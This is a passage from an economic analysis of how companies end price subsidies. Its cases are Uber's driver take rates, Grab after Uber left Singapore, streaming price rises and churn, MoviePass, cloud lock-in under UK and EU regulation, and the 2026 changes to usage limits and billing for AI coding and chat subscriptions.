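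Fares and driver pay could now move separately. With a 25% commission, raising a $20 fare to $24 would have raised the driver's pay from $15 to $18. Under the new system, Uber could charge the passenger $24 and still pay the driver $15.

Uber (2026) reported $9.8 billion of free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital spending) for 2025. Three years at that rate would match its earlier losses, not counting any return for investors.

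### Fares rose faster than driver pay

New York City publishes data on almost every ride-hailing trip. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (Konishi, Ramakrishnan and Waheed, 2023) covers about 50 million rides from four months between February 2019 and April 2022. The median fare rose 50%, from $12.22 to $18.39, while median driver pay rose 31%, from $10.99 to $14.41.

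Dividing the study's totals by the number of rides shows where the money went:

| Month | Average fare | Average driver pay | Left for the company | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | $16.53 | $15.04 | $1.49 | 9% |
| October 2019 | $17.94 | $15.06 | $2.88 | 16% |
| April 2020 | $15.72 | $12.35 | $3.37 | 21% |
| April 2022 | $22.56 | $17.90 | $4.66 | 21% |

From February 2019, the first month in the data, to the last, the companies kept just over half of the increase in the average fare. But a city rule setting minimum pay for drivers took effect that February, and the companies' share may have been unusually low while they adjusted. If the increase is measured from October 2019 instead, they kept just under 40% of it.

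Konishi and colleagues wrote the study for a drivers' union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, although anyone can check the data. The records don't distinguish standard rides from premium ones, so a shift to more expensive cars would look like a fare increase. They don't identify drivers either, so they can't show what any driver earned per hour.

Elsewhere in the US, researchers have to rely on drivers who share their records. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber's take rate rose from about 32% in 2022 to 42% by late 2024, but according to AllMind, a financial news site, he based this on a single driver's data. His 2026 update, described in Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026), covers about 50,000 trips over nine years by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. He estimates that the take rate is above 50% in some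 cities, compared with no more than 20% a decade ago. The long records help track changes over time, but three drivers can't represent the whole country.

*Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union report, found a similar pattern in a larger sample, using tax data covering more than 1.4 million trips. Uber's average take per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it was about 35% of the fare.

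Gridwise, which analyzes gig workers' trip records, found a smaller gap between fares and pay. *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (Shibu, 2026) reports Gridwise's finding that in 2025 average fares rose 9.6%, driver pay per trip rose 3.6%, and the fees kept by the platforms rose about 33%. Of 1,000 customers surveyed, 60% said they had cut back because of higher prices, yet Uber and Lyft both continued to grow.

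Drivers have done better since then. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) reports that pay per trip was 7.6% higher than a year earlier, while average prices were 8.8% higher on Uber and 6.2% higher on Lyft. Part of the price increase came from premium rides, which grew from 14% to 20% of Uber trips in two years. But Uber's median price also rose 10.3% in a year, so people taking ordinary rides probably paid more too.

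### How much Uber keeps

Uber disputes the high take rates. It says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025, less than half of Sherman's estimate.

Much of the disagreement is about insurance. Suppose a passenger pays $20, the driver receives $11, insurance costs $5 and Uber keeps $4. Uber's take rate is 45% if insurance counts as part of its share and 20% if it doesn't. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues for excluding insurance, because states require the coverage and Uber doesn't keep the money. In December 2025, insurance made up 31% of the average fare in California and 14% in Colorado. Uber also says that its US insurance costs per trip have risen by more than 50% in a few years, which would raise a take rate that includes insurance even if Uber's own share stayed the same.

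Insurance probably doesn't explain all of Sherman's result. It made up 15% of the average fare in Texas and 17% in Florida, where his three drivers worked. Subtracting it from a take rate of just over 50% leaves about 35%, still well above Uber's figure. Gridwise's average Uber fee of $5.30, which seems to exclude insurance, is 22% of the average price, much closer to Uber's figure.

Government fees account for most of a similar disagreement in New York. Uber told The City, a local news site, that its take rate in April 2022 was 16.4% and that government fees made up more than 18% of what riders paid. Konishi and colleagues left those fees out of the fare. If fees were 18% of the full payment, the study's 20.7% share of the remaining 82% is about 17% of the full payment, close to Uber's figure. Leaving out fees doesn't explain why the companies' share doubled, however, because the researchers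 did so in every month.

The type of average can matter as much as the costs included. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who had obtained their records from Uber under data protection law. In 2023 Uber replaced its fixed 25% commission in the UK with one that varied by trip. The mean take rate stayed at 25%, as Uber had said, but the median rose to 29%. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), gives only the increase to 29%.

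Uber's income could rise even though the mean percentage it took per trip did not change, because Uber takes a larger percentage of more expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, or about 33%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving passengers.

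### Why higher fares don't raise hourly pay for long

UK drivers' average hourly pay fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before the cost of running a car. Uber doesn't count time spent waiting for a trip as work, and by its definition hourly pay fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between trips.

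Hall and colleagues found that when Uber raised fares in the US cities they studied, drivers received their usual share and at first earned more per hour. Drivers then worked longer hours while passengers took fewer trips, so each driver spent more time waiting. The extra waiting brought hourly earnings back close to their old level after about eight weeks.

A 10% increase in the base fare reduced the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers by about 7%. It also reduced surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times, by about 2%. Multiplying the three effects gives:

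1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 ≈ 1.00

The direct estimate was a 0.7% rise in hourly earnings, which could easily be due to chance. Passengers waited about 6% less for a car, but Hall and colleagues concluded that this didn't make up for the higher fares. Two of the three researchers were Uber employees and shareholders, so they had a financial interest in the subject and unusually good data.

The same process worked in reverse after the fare cuts of 2015 and 2016, when drivers spent more of their time with passengers and their hourly earnings showed little lasting change. Ending a passenger subsidy therefore needn't change drivers' hourly pay much, as long as drivers receive a fixed share of the fare. Since 2022, however, Uber has been able to raise a fare without raising the driver's pay for that trip. When it does, drivers lose some passengers without first earning more.

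New York limited this adjustment by capping the number of for-hire vehicles and setting minimum driver pay. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) found that driver pay rose about 9% in the first year of the pay rule, before the pandemic. Fares rose only slightly more than in Chicago, which had no such rule, so the rule is unlikely to explain much of New York's later fare increase.

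### Inflation, the pandemic and pricing software

US consumer prices rose about 14% between February 2019 and April 2022. If New York's median fare had risen only with inflation, it would have gone from $12.22 to about $14, but it reached $18.39. Inflation also doesn't explain why the companies kept a larger share of fares (the take rate), because it would raise fares and driver pay together. The take rate therefore shows how far the companies had moved away from subsidized rides better than the fare does.

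The pandemic affected both fares and driver pay. By April 2020 most passengers had disappeared and driver pay had fallen, but the median fare had hardly changed since February 2019. Fares rose later, as passengers returned. Companies may also have had to pay more to bring drivers back, since Gridwise's national figure for pay per trip peaked in 2021 and didn't exceed that level until the spring of 2026.

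Pricing software is harder to separate from the end of subsidies because it gave Uber a new way to cut them. Uber can charge more for some trips and keep subsidizing others. Binns and colleagues found UK trips after the 2023 change on which the fare didn't cover the driver's pay. They can't tell how much of the fall in hourly pay was due to the software, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Their sample may also overrepresent dissatisfied drivers, because the drivers volunteered through a group that helps workers challenge the platforms.

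### Singapore after Uber left

Singapore's price war ended before the pandemic. In March 2018 Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. The two companies had been each other's closest competitors in Singapore, and both were losing money there. After the sale, Grab had around 80% of the market.

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) ordered Grab in April to keep its base fares, its limit on surge pricing and its driver commission at their earlier levels. Grab could still reduce discounts, and it did. CCCS's *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018) reports that the average fare after discounts rose by 10 to 15% between March and July. Grab denied raising fares, according to The Edge Singapore's *Singapore's competition watchdog fines Grab and Uber*. Its denial is consistent with CCCS's finding only if "fares" means prices before discounts.

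Grab and Uber argued that the old prices were unsustainable and would have risen anyway. Grab also pointed out that it had started cutting discounts before the sale. CCCS replied that discounts fell faster afterwards. It also compared two projections of how much money Grab would need, one of which already allowed for some reduction in discounts without the sale. From the difference, it estimated that the sale would raise fares after discounts by 20 to 30% on average until 2021. Grab objected that some of the money was for its payments business, but projected spending on payments was the same in both projections.

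The measured increase is stronger evidence than the estimate, which assumes that all the extra money would have gone on discounts. Inflation had little time to matter in four months, and the order stopped Grab from introducing a new pricing formula. CCCS didn't compare Singapore with a similar city where Uber had stayed, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The increase also shows the effect of losing a rival more than that of running out of investors' money. Grab could cut its discounts because passengers had few good alternatives.

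New companies entered the market but remained small. CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) attributes this to network effects and to contracts that tied taxi companies, car rental firms and some drivers to Grab. The regulator banned those exclusive arrangements and fined Grab and Uber about S$13 million in total. It lifted its orders on Grab in November 2020, after new transport rules required ride-hailing companies to let their drivers work for competitors. CCCS (2021) reports that Uber lost its appeal the following month.

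### Taxis and smaller rivals

Cheap rides did lasting damage to some competitors. In New York, taxi owners need a permit called a medallion to pick up passengers who hail a cab on the street. Vice's *Uber and Lyft Are Being Forced to Pay* reported that the price of a medallion had fallen from a peak of more than $1 million to about $200,000. Many drivers had put their savings into a medallion, and Uber's later fare increases couldn't undo their losses.

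People who still drive taxis have recovered better than medallion owners. The NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission (2023) found that taxi drivers made an average of $800 more than Uber and Lyft drivers in September 2022. Konishi and colleagues describe Juno and Via, two smaller apps that operated in New York in 2019, as defunct.

Buses and trains don't seem to limit ride-hailing prices much. CCCS concluded that Singapore's public transport wasn't a close enough substitute to stop Grab from raising fares. Taxis put some pressure on Grab, but customers couldn't book private-hire cars through the largest taxi company's app, which calculated fares with the ordinary taxi meter formula.

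### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that a driver's time doesn't get cheaper each year. Driver pay averaged $15.78 per trip in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise. That was most of what passengers paid, which averaged $24.62 on Uber and $19.83 on Lyft. A ride-hailing company can save money by keeping drivers busier, as Uber did from 2014 to 2017, but passengers wait longer if too few cars are free. Once those savings run out, the company has to charge passengers more or pay drivers less to end a loss. Driverless cars could eventually change this, but they make up only about 0.1% of Uber's rides, according to AllMind's *Dara Khosrowshahi Just Delivered Incredible News for Uber Stock Investors*.

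AI companies can end a subsidy without raising the price if the cost of running a model falls far enough. Ride-hailing companies could not cut the cost of a driver's hour as fast as the price of GPT-4-level performance fell. Heavy AI users are more like Uber riders, because their longer tasks can cancel out the savings.

Uber could also recover some of its losses from drivers, who are numerous and have little bargaining power. AI companies buy mainly from chip makers and cloud companies, which can refuse a lower price much more easily.

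Singapore better illustrates what might happen if competition between AI companies collapsed. Grab's discounts shrank after its closest rival left and small competitors couldn't attract enough drivers. But OpenAI and Anthropic still have strong rivals, and a new AI supplier doesn't need to recruit drivers near its customers.

Grab raised prices by cutting discounts while leaving the listed fare unchanged. This method would work just as well for an AI company, which could lower the usage limit on a flat-rate plan and keep the monthly fee the same.

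## What happened in streaming and cloud computing

Streaming subscribers can cancel in a few minutes, and millions do so every month, but this hasn't kept prices low. Disney+ costs three times as much as it did in 2019. Cloud computing customers almost never change provider, yet their prices have risen for some services and fallen for others. The effects of lock-in on these customers are clearer in the terms for leaving than in the prices.

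### From launch prices to current ones

Disney+ launched in 2019 at $6.99 a month, according to IBC. That price didn't cover Disney's costs. Its streaming services lost $512 million in one quarter of 2023, according to Buckley's *Disney hikes streaming prices as much as 27% to narrow losses* (2023). They first made a profit in 2024. Disney has raised the price every year since 2022. CBS News' *Disney is raising prices for Disney+ and Hulu* gives the ad-free price in September 2026 as $21.49. General inflation accounts for only about $2 of the $14.50 increase.

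Netflix borrowed heavily to make programs in the 2010s but reported profits, and it raised its price more gradually. Its standard plan cost $7.99 in 2011 and $19.99 in 2026 (The Shortcut, *Netflix price increase*). The price rose by $1 in 2017 (Fortune, 2017). In *Netflix Announces Its Biggest Streaming Price Increase Ever*, Reisinger (2019) attributed the next increase, of $2, to the rising cost of programs and growing competition from Disney and others. The price rose by another $1.50 in 2022 (Shaw, *Netflix hikes monthly subscription prices as much as $2*, 2022).

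| Year | Netflix standard plan | Disney+ without ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $7.99 | Not launched |
| 2017 | $10.99 | Not launched |
| 2019 | $13 | $6.99 |
| 2023 | $15.49 | $14 |
| 2025 | $17.99 | $18.99 |
| 2026 | $19.99 | $21.49 |

Some customers pay less for each service than its standalone price because they buy a bundle. Disney sells Disney+ and Hulu, its other streaming service, together for $12.99 a month with ads, only 50 cents more than either costs alone. It left that price unchanged in September 2026 while raising most of its other streaming prices. A bundle subscriber who stops watching Hulu would save only 50 cents a month by dropping it, so Disney can discourage cancellations without charging an exit fee.

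### Ads, passwords and removed titles

Viewers who don't want to pay $20 a month can choose Netflix's plan with ads, which costs $8.99, according to TheWrap. Netflix stopped offering its cheapest plan without ads in 2023, as Quartz notes, so avoiding ads now costs at least $11 a month more.

The research firm Antenna estimates in *From experiment to engine* that Americans have more than 110 million of the cheaper streaming plans with ads, not counting Amazon Prime Video. Among subscribers to services that offer such a plan, 48% have it. Advertisers now in effect pay part of the subsidy that investors used to pay, and viewers spend time watching ads in return.

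Netflix once tolerated password sharing between households but now charges for it. Two friends in different homes who shared a standard plan in late 2017 paid $10.99 between them. Today they would pay $19.99 for the plan and $9.99 to add the second friend without ads, or $29.98 in total. That is 173% more, while the plan's listed price rose 82%.

Disney also cut costs in 2023 by removing dozens of films and series from Disney+ and Hulu, including some it had made itself. Subscribers could no longer watch everything they had joined for.

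Streaming did not necessarily get worse overall. Netflix planned to spend $20 billion on programs in 2026, up from $18 billion in 2025, according to Quartz. This 11% increase matches the rise in its standard price. Cloudwards' *Netflix Raises Prices. Again* objects that subscribers got no new features in any plan, and concludes that Netflix charges more because it can. Higher spending and Netflix's ability to charge more may each partly explain the price rise. Some subscribers value extra spending on live sports highly, while others pay the same increase and get nothing from it.

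### Canceling and coming back

Antenna measures churn as the number of cancellations in a month divided by the number of subscribers at the end of the month before. The average for the large US services rose from about 2% in 2019 to almost 6% in 2023, according to The Streamable's *Streaming Churn Rate Up 300% in 4 Years*, then fell to 4.6% in 2025, according to Antenna (2026). MediaPost's *Netflix Monthly Subscriber Churn Still Lowest At 2%* (2026) gives Antenna's figures for May 2026. If each month's rate stayed the same and applied equally to everyone, it would leave the following shares of subscribers after a year:

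| Service | Cancel each month | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 2% | 78% |
| Disney+ | 3% | 69% |
| Average of nine services | 4% | 61% |
| Peacock | 7% | 42% |

New subscribers leave much faster than established ones. Antenna finds that 60% of people who sign up for a streaming service cancel within their first year, while the average monthly cancellation rate implies only 39%. The services therefore have to replace many customers just to stay the same size. In the first quarter of 2026, they gained 44.1 million sign-ups and lost 40.8 million subscriptions, according to Antenna's *Premium SVOD in Q1'26*.

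Screenvoice, citing Antenna's data for 2024, reports that 45% of people who cancel a streaming service resubscribe to it within a year. Antenna also calculates net churn, which subtracts returning customers from cancellations. In September 2024, churn was 5.3% and net churn was 3.1%. For a service with 1,000 subscribers, that would mean 53 people leaving in a month and 22 earlier subscribers coming back.

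Canceling streaming services and returning later has become a common way to save money. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), the share of Americans who add and drop services by season rose from 21% in 2019 to 50% in 2025.

Discounts don't seem to create especially loyal customers. Antenna followed people who signed up through Black Friday offers in 2024 and found that 36% remained after 12 months, the same as for streaming services overall. But this is weak evidence about what happens when a discount ends, because the Disney+ and Hulu offers lasted the full 12 months.

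### Why easy exit didn't keep prices low

Farrell and Klemperer's reasoning implies that the later price should end up close to cost when customers can switch very easily, as they can in streaming. Much of the price increase at Disney+ fits this prediction, because the service started well below cost. Disney could stop losing money on subscribers without locking them in, as long as enough of them thought the service was worth the higher price.

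A rival's lower price also matters less when the rival sells something different. Someone who leaves Netflix for Disney+ loses Netflix's own series, even if canceling is easy. Streaming companies compete partly by spending more on exclusive programs, which raises their costs. They have mostly raised prices over the same years.

In Deloitte's *From Subscribers to Superfans* (2026), 61% of respondents nevertheless said they would cancel their favorite service if it cost $5 a month more. Few seem to cancel when the price rises in smaller steps. Disney's last two increases were each under $5 but together added $5.50 in eleven months. Netflix's churn stayed at 2% in the spring of 2026 despite a $2 increase in March, although some existing customers had been paying the new price for only a few weeks by May.

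Households in Deloitte's survey spent an average of $69 a month on streaming, the same as a year earlier. They probably kept their spending steady by choosing plans with ads and canceling services they weren't using. Being able to cancel easily helped them control their bills, even though it didn't make the companies lower their prices.

### Cable companies and smaller services

Cheap streaming took customers from cable and satellite television, and higher streaming prices haven't brought them back. The Desk's *Antenna* (2026) reports that 72% of people who cancel traditional pay television already have a large streaming service. Even after the price increases, a viewer who replaces cable with two such services usually pays less. Cable and satellite companies have responded by offering their competitors' services. Charter and DirecTV give some customers free access to streaming services so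 that fewer of them leave, according to S&P Global's *Pay TV reinvented* (2026).

Smaller streaming services have survived, but some still need their owners' money. Peacock, owned by the media company Comcast, lost $432 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about $3 a month for each of its 46 million subscribers. The loss was probably larger than usual because the quarter included the Winter Olympics and the Super Bowl.

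Some competitors may disappear through mergers. Disney has been moving Hulu into the Disney+ app (Buckley, *Disney Is Raising Streaming Prices to as Much as $19 a Month*, 2025). Netflix tried to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns HBO Max, but the deal fell through in a bidding war with Paramount. A sale to either company would leave viewers with one fewer independent service.

### MoviePass ran out of money

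MoviePass, a subscription service for cinema tickets, had no chance to raise its price gradually. In August 2017 it cut its fee to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It paid cinemas the ordinary ticket price, about $9 on average, so a subscriber who saw two films a month cost the company nearly twice the fee. More than 3 million people joined within a year.

MoviePass ran short of cash in July 2018, limited subscribers to three films a month soon afterwards, and closed in September 2019. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that the company had deliberately stopped frequent users from seeing films, in some cases by invalidating their passwords. Subscribers lost the low price but could still buy tickets at the cinema.

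AMC, the largest US cinema chain, started its own subscription in June 2018 at $19.95 a month for three films a week. AMC could fill an empty seat with a subscriber at little extra cost, while MoviePass had to buy a ticket every time. Similarly, Anthropic pays only the cost of running its model, while a startup that resells the model pays the much higher API price. A startup that offers unlimited use for a flat fee could therefore fail even if Anthropic makes money on a similar plan.

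### How cloud customers become locked in

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage so that customers don't have to buy their own machines. They often give startups free credits. A startup with $100,000 in credits might pay nothing for a year, but by then it has stored its data with one provider and written its software to run there, which makes it harder to leave.

Moving the data out can cost money too, because providers have traditionally charged egress fees based on how much data leaves their cloud. At 5 cents per gigabyte, for example, a company would pay $10,000 to move 200 terabytes. A company that uses two clouds at once may pay these fees repeatedly as data moves between them.

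Cloud companies also offer discounts to large customers that commit to a minimum spend, as Anthropic does. Software is usually a bigger obstacle to leaving than these commitments. For example, a developer can use a database that runs on any cloud, or one that only Amazon offers, which connects easily to Amazon's other services. Amazon's database saves work at first, but the developer may have to rewrite part of the software to leave.

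### What the UK regulator found

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with their original provider after ten years. Streaming services lose a larger share of their customers in a month than cloud providers do in a year, though the figures aren't fully comparable because many streaming customers cancel without switching to a rival.

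Customers told the CMA that switching providers is usually not worthwhile. Egress fees discourage switching, especially for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Differences between the providers' software, delays in sending data between clouds, and having staff who know only one provider's tools also discourage it. Large companies often use several clouds, but most still spend the bulk of their cloud budget with one provider.

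The CMA concluded that free credits weren't harming competition at the time, although they could if they became larger or covered more services. It also found that rivals could profitably compete for customers who had minimum-spend discounts. It objected mainly to the obstacles to leaving a provider, the small number of large providers, and the way Microsoft licenses its software. Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges its own cloud customers, which makes the rival clouds more expensive to use.

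Customers may also have rarely switched because they were satisfied, and many did praise the quality and new features of cloud services. High returns and the dominance of two companies are stronger evidence of weak competition than the low switching rate. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. They each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5 to 10%.

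Some cloud prices rose and others fell, so lock-in didn't lead to a general price increase. A falling price can still be higher than it would be with more competition. Suppose a provider's cost for a service drops from $70 to $49 and it cuts the price from $100 to $90. Customers pay 10% less, but the provider's margin rises from 30% to 46%.

As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above those of a competitive market would cost UK customers, who spent £10.5 billion in 2024, about £500 million extra a year. It didn't estimate how much customers actually overpay.

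### New rules for leaving

Since January 11, 2024, the EU's Data Act has barred cloud providers from charging customers more than cost for switching to another provider, and it bans switching charges entirely from January 2027. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* reports that IBM planned to follow this timetable for customers in the EU but not in the UK.

In 2025 the CMA's investigators recommended looking into whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary changes, listed in its March decision, *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). UK customers who switch get at least 180 days to move their data for free, even if they move only one service. AWS had previously allowed 90 days and Microsoft 60. Customers who use several clouds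 pay no more than cost to transfer data between them.

Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments to the CMA aren't binding. But the companies agreed to write the new egress terms into customers' contracts, so customers can enforce those terms even though the CMA can't. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the decision surprising and asked whether the CMA was using its powers enough.

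By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped their switching fees and begun connecting their data centers directly to rivals' clouds, as Stanciuc reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move software between providers. It plans another review in spring 2027 and could still open a full investigation.

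Removing the fees may not change much. Hogg and Bulla of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy research group, argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026) that fee waivers have done little for competition and that lawmakers should target product bundles. The CMA's findings partly support them, because customers who transfer their data for free still have to rewrite software and retrain staff. But six months is too short to judge, because a large company can take longer to move. The CMA was still collecting evidence on switching until December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

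Microsoft may face stricter rules for its business software. In October the CMA proposed giving it strategic market status for a group of products that includes Windows and Office. The regulator wants to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and says its products work with competitors'. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

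### AI companies as cloud customers

AI developers can become locked in to a cloud provider too. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of their investors' money on those investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers.

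Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer, which must spend $700 million of it on the investor's cloud. The investor gets most of its money back as sales and keeps its shares. The developer gets computing power it might not otherwise afford, but it adapts its systems to one company's machines. Anthropic was better placed than a developer with a single cloud investor because it could use Amazon's cloud or Google's.

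### Comparing the two markets

| | Streaming | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Launch prices that didn't cover costs | Free credits and discounts |
| Switching cost | Almost none | High, mainly because of software and staff skills |
| Later price | Disney+ tripled in seven years | Some prices rose and others fell |
| Later quality | More spending on programs, but also ads and limits on sharing | Customers praise quality and new features |
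| Surviving rivals | Several large services, including some that lose money | Two leaders, with Google well behind |

AI subscriptions, like streaming subscriptions, are easy to cancel, but chatbots are closer substitutes for each other than streaming services are. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can ask another chatbot to draft the same letter, whereas a Netflix subscriber can't watch the same series on Disney+. An AI company would therefore find it harder than Netflix to raise its price alone, though several could raise prices around the same time, as the streaming services did.

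Businesses that build AI into their software are more like cloud customers than streaming subscribers, but they seem to leave more readily. By Rolfes's figures, about 12% of OpenAI's enterprise customers leave within a year, while fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch. Some of the businesses that left OpenAI may have stopped using AI altogether rather than switched to another provider.

A business can also be locked in to a cloud provider without being locked in to an AI model. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud can try another developer's model there without moving its data. Amazon may therefore find it easier than Anthropic to raise the bank's prices.

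## How AI subsidies are being withdrawn

AI companies withdrew several subsidies in 2026 without raising advertised prices. They charged for usage that a flat fee used to cover, lowered usage limits, or removed their best model from cheaper plans. Over the same period, competition pushed token prices down, and OpenAI and Anthropic dropped or softened several of the subsidy cuts they had announced.

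### Metered billing

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. Subscribers used to get a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost them the same as a coding session lasting several hours. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the growing inference cost and that the premium request system was "no longer sustainable". On April 27, it announced that it would bill by tokens from June 1 (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*).

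GitHub didn't change Copilot's subscription fees. Copilot Pro, for example, still costs $10 a month, but the fee now buys $10 of credits, which subscribers spend on tokens at each model's API price, with no discount. Code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, is still included and uses no credits. Subscribers who ran out of premium requests could previously continue with a cheaper model, but GitHub has removed that option.

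GitHub initially gave business customers more generous terms. Their plan costs $19 per user and normally includes $19 of credits, but GitHub raised the credits to $30 for June, July and August. The allowance was then due to fall by 37%, back to $19, while the fee stayed the same.

Annual subscribers could keep the old system until their plan ran out, but GitHub raised its multipliers, the number of premium requests that each use of a model uses up. The table shows some of the changes listed in GitHub's *Model multipliers for annual plans* and how many times a subscriber could use each model with an allowance of 300 premium requests.

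| Model | Multiplier before June 1, 2026 | Multiplier after | Uses before | Uses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 27 | 100 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 300 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 6 | 300 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 909 | 909 |

Someone who relied on Opus 4.6 lost 89% of the usage they had already paid for, although they could cancel and get a refund for the remaining months. Someone who used Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost nothing. GitHub resells Claude, so it may have been less able than Anthropic to absorb the cost of heavy use.

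Metering hasn't replaced flat fees everywhere. In April OpenAI began offering companies Codex with no fixed fee per user, charging only for tokens. OpenAI stopped selling this option to new users on its Business plan on June 24, according to its *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026).

### Lower limits for the same fee

OpenAI changed its limits repeatedly in 2026. In April it added a $100 version of Pro to the existing $200 plan, with five times the Codex usage of the $20 Plus plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex* reported that the limits shown for the new plan included a temporary doubling until May 31. Anyone who joined in April was therefore due to lose half their allowance within two months.

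In August OpenAI restored a five-hour usage limit for Plus subscribers using Codex and Work, its agent for office tasks. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the limit after releasing GPT-5.6 and said that restoring it would help manage computing resources. Such a limit can stop people from using their whole weekly allowance in one day without reducing the allowance itself.

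A much larger cut was supposed to follow. According to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced on September 29 that its $200 plan would soon include only half as much use of Codex and Work. Subscribers who used their whole allowance would have paid twice as much per token. OpenAI introduced its $500 plan the same day, so subscribers who needed more could upgrade.

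Subscribers objected, and on October 29 OpenAI abandoned the cut. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that it also doubled the limits on the $100 and $500 plans. According to 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026), some subscribers to the $200 plan already had the lower allowance, and OpenAI raised theirs to match everyone else's. The reversal puts the $200 plan's break-even utilization back near SemiAnalysis's original estimate of 5.7%.

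Anthropic's main change in September shows how much the description of a cut depends on the starting point. During the summer it had temporarily raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%. From September 14 it replaced this with a permanent increase of 25%. If the standard limit was 100 units, subscribers went from 150 to 125:

125 / 150 − 1 ≈ −17%

Anthropic gave both percentages in its announcement, which the programmer Reece (2026) called convoluted and "actually bad news". Megalaa and colleagues instead count the change among the planned cuts that Anthropic walked back, presumably because Anthropic could have ended the whole temporary increase.

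Subscribers often can't measure such changes. From December 2026, ChatGPT, Work and Codex share one allowance on OpenAI's Plus, Pro and Business plans, and OpenAI measures it in tokens instead of messages. Quick chats in Instant mode don't count toward it. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the allowance's size, so subscribers can't compare it with the old limits.

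### Restrictions on outside tools and top models

Many Claude subscribers had connected their flat-rate plans to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw use under these plans and began charging for it separately. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes the company's email, which offered a one-time credit equal to the monthly fee.

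The Next Web (2026) put the increase at up to 50 times what some users had been paying. The only detailed cost estimate in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* suggests a smaller but still severe increase. A Forrester analyst with a Claude Max plan calculated that the same assistant would cost $25 to $50 a day, which the analyst found unacceptable. Over 30 days, that is $750 to $1,500, or about four to eight times the $200 fee for the Max 20x plan.

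In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit. Many customers replied angrily, and some said they were switching to Codex. OpenAI then offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused the separate credit on June 15. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use of outside apps still counts toward a subscriber's ordinary limits, so the flat fee again covers at least some of this use.

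Access to Claude Fable 5 changed even more often. In early July, Anthropic let paying subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model. It planned to end this promotion on July 8 but extended it to July 12 after complaints (Sharma, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*). It then made Fable 5 a regular part of the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans.

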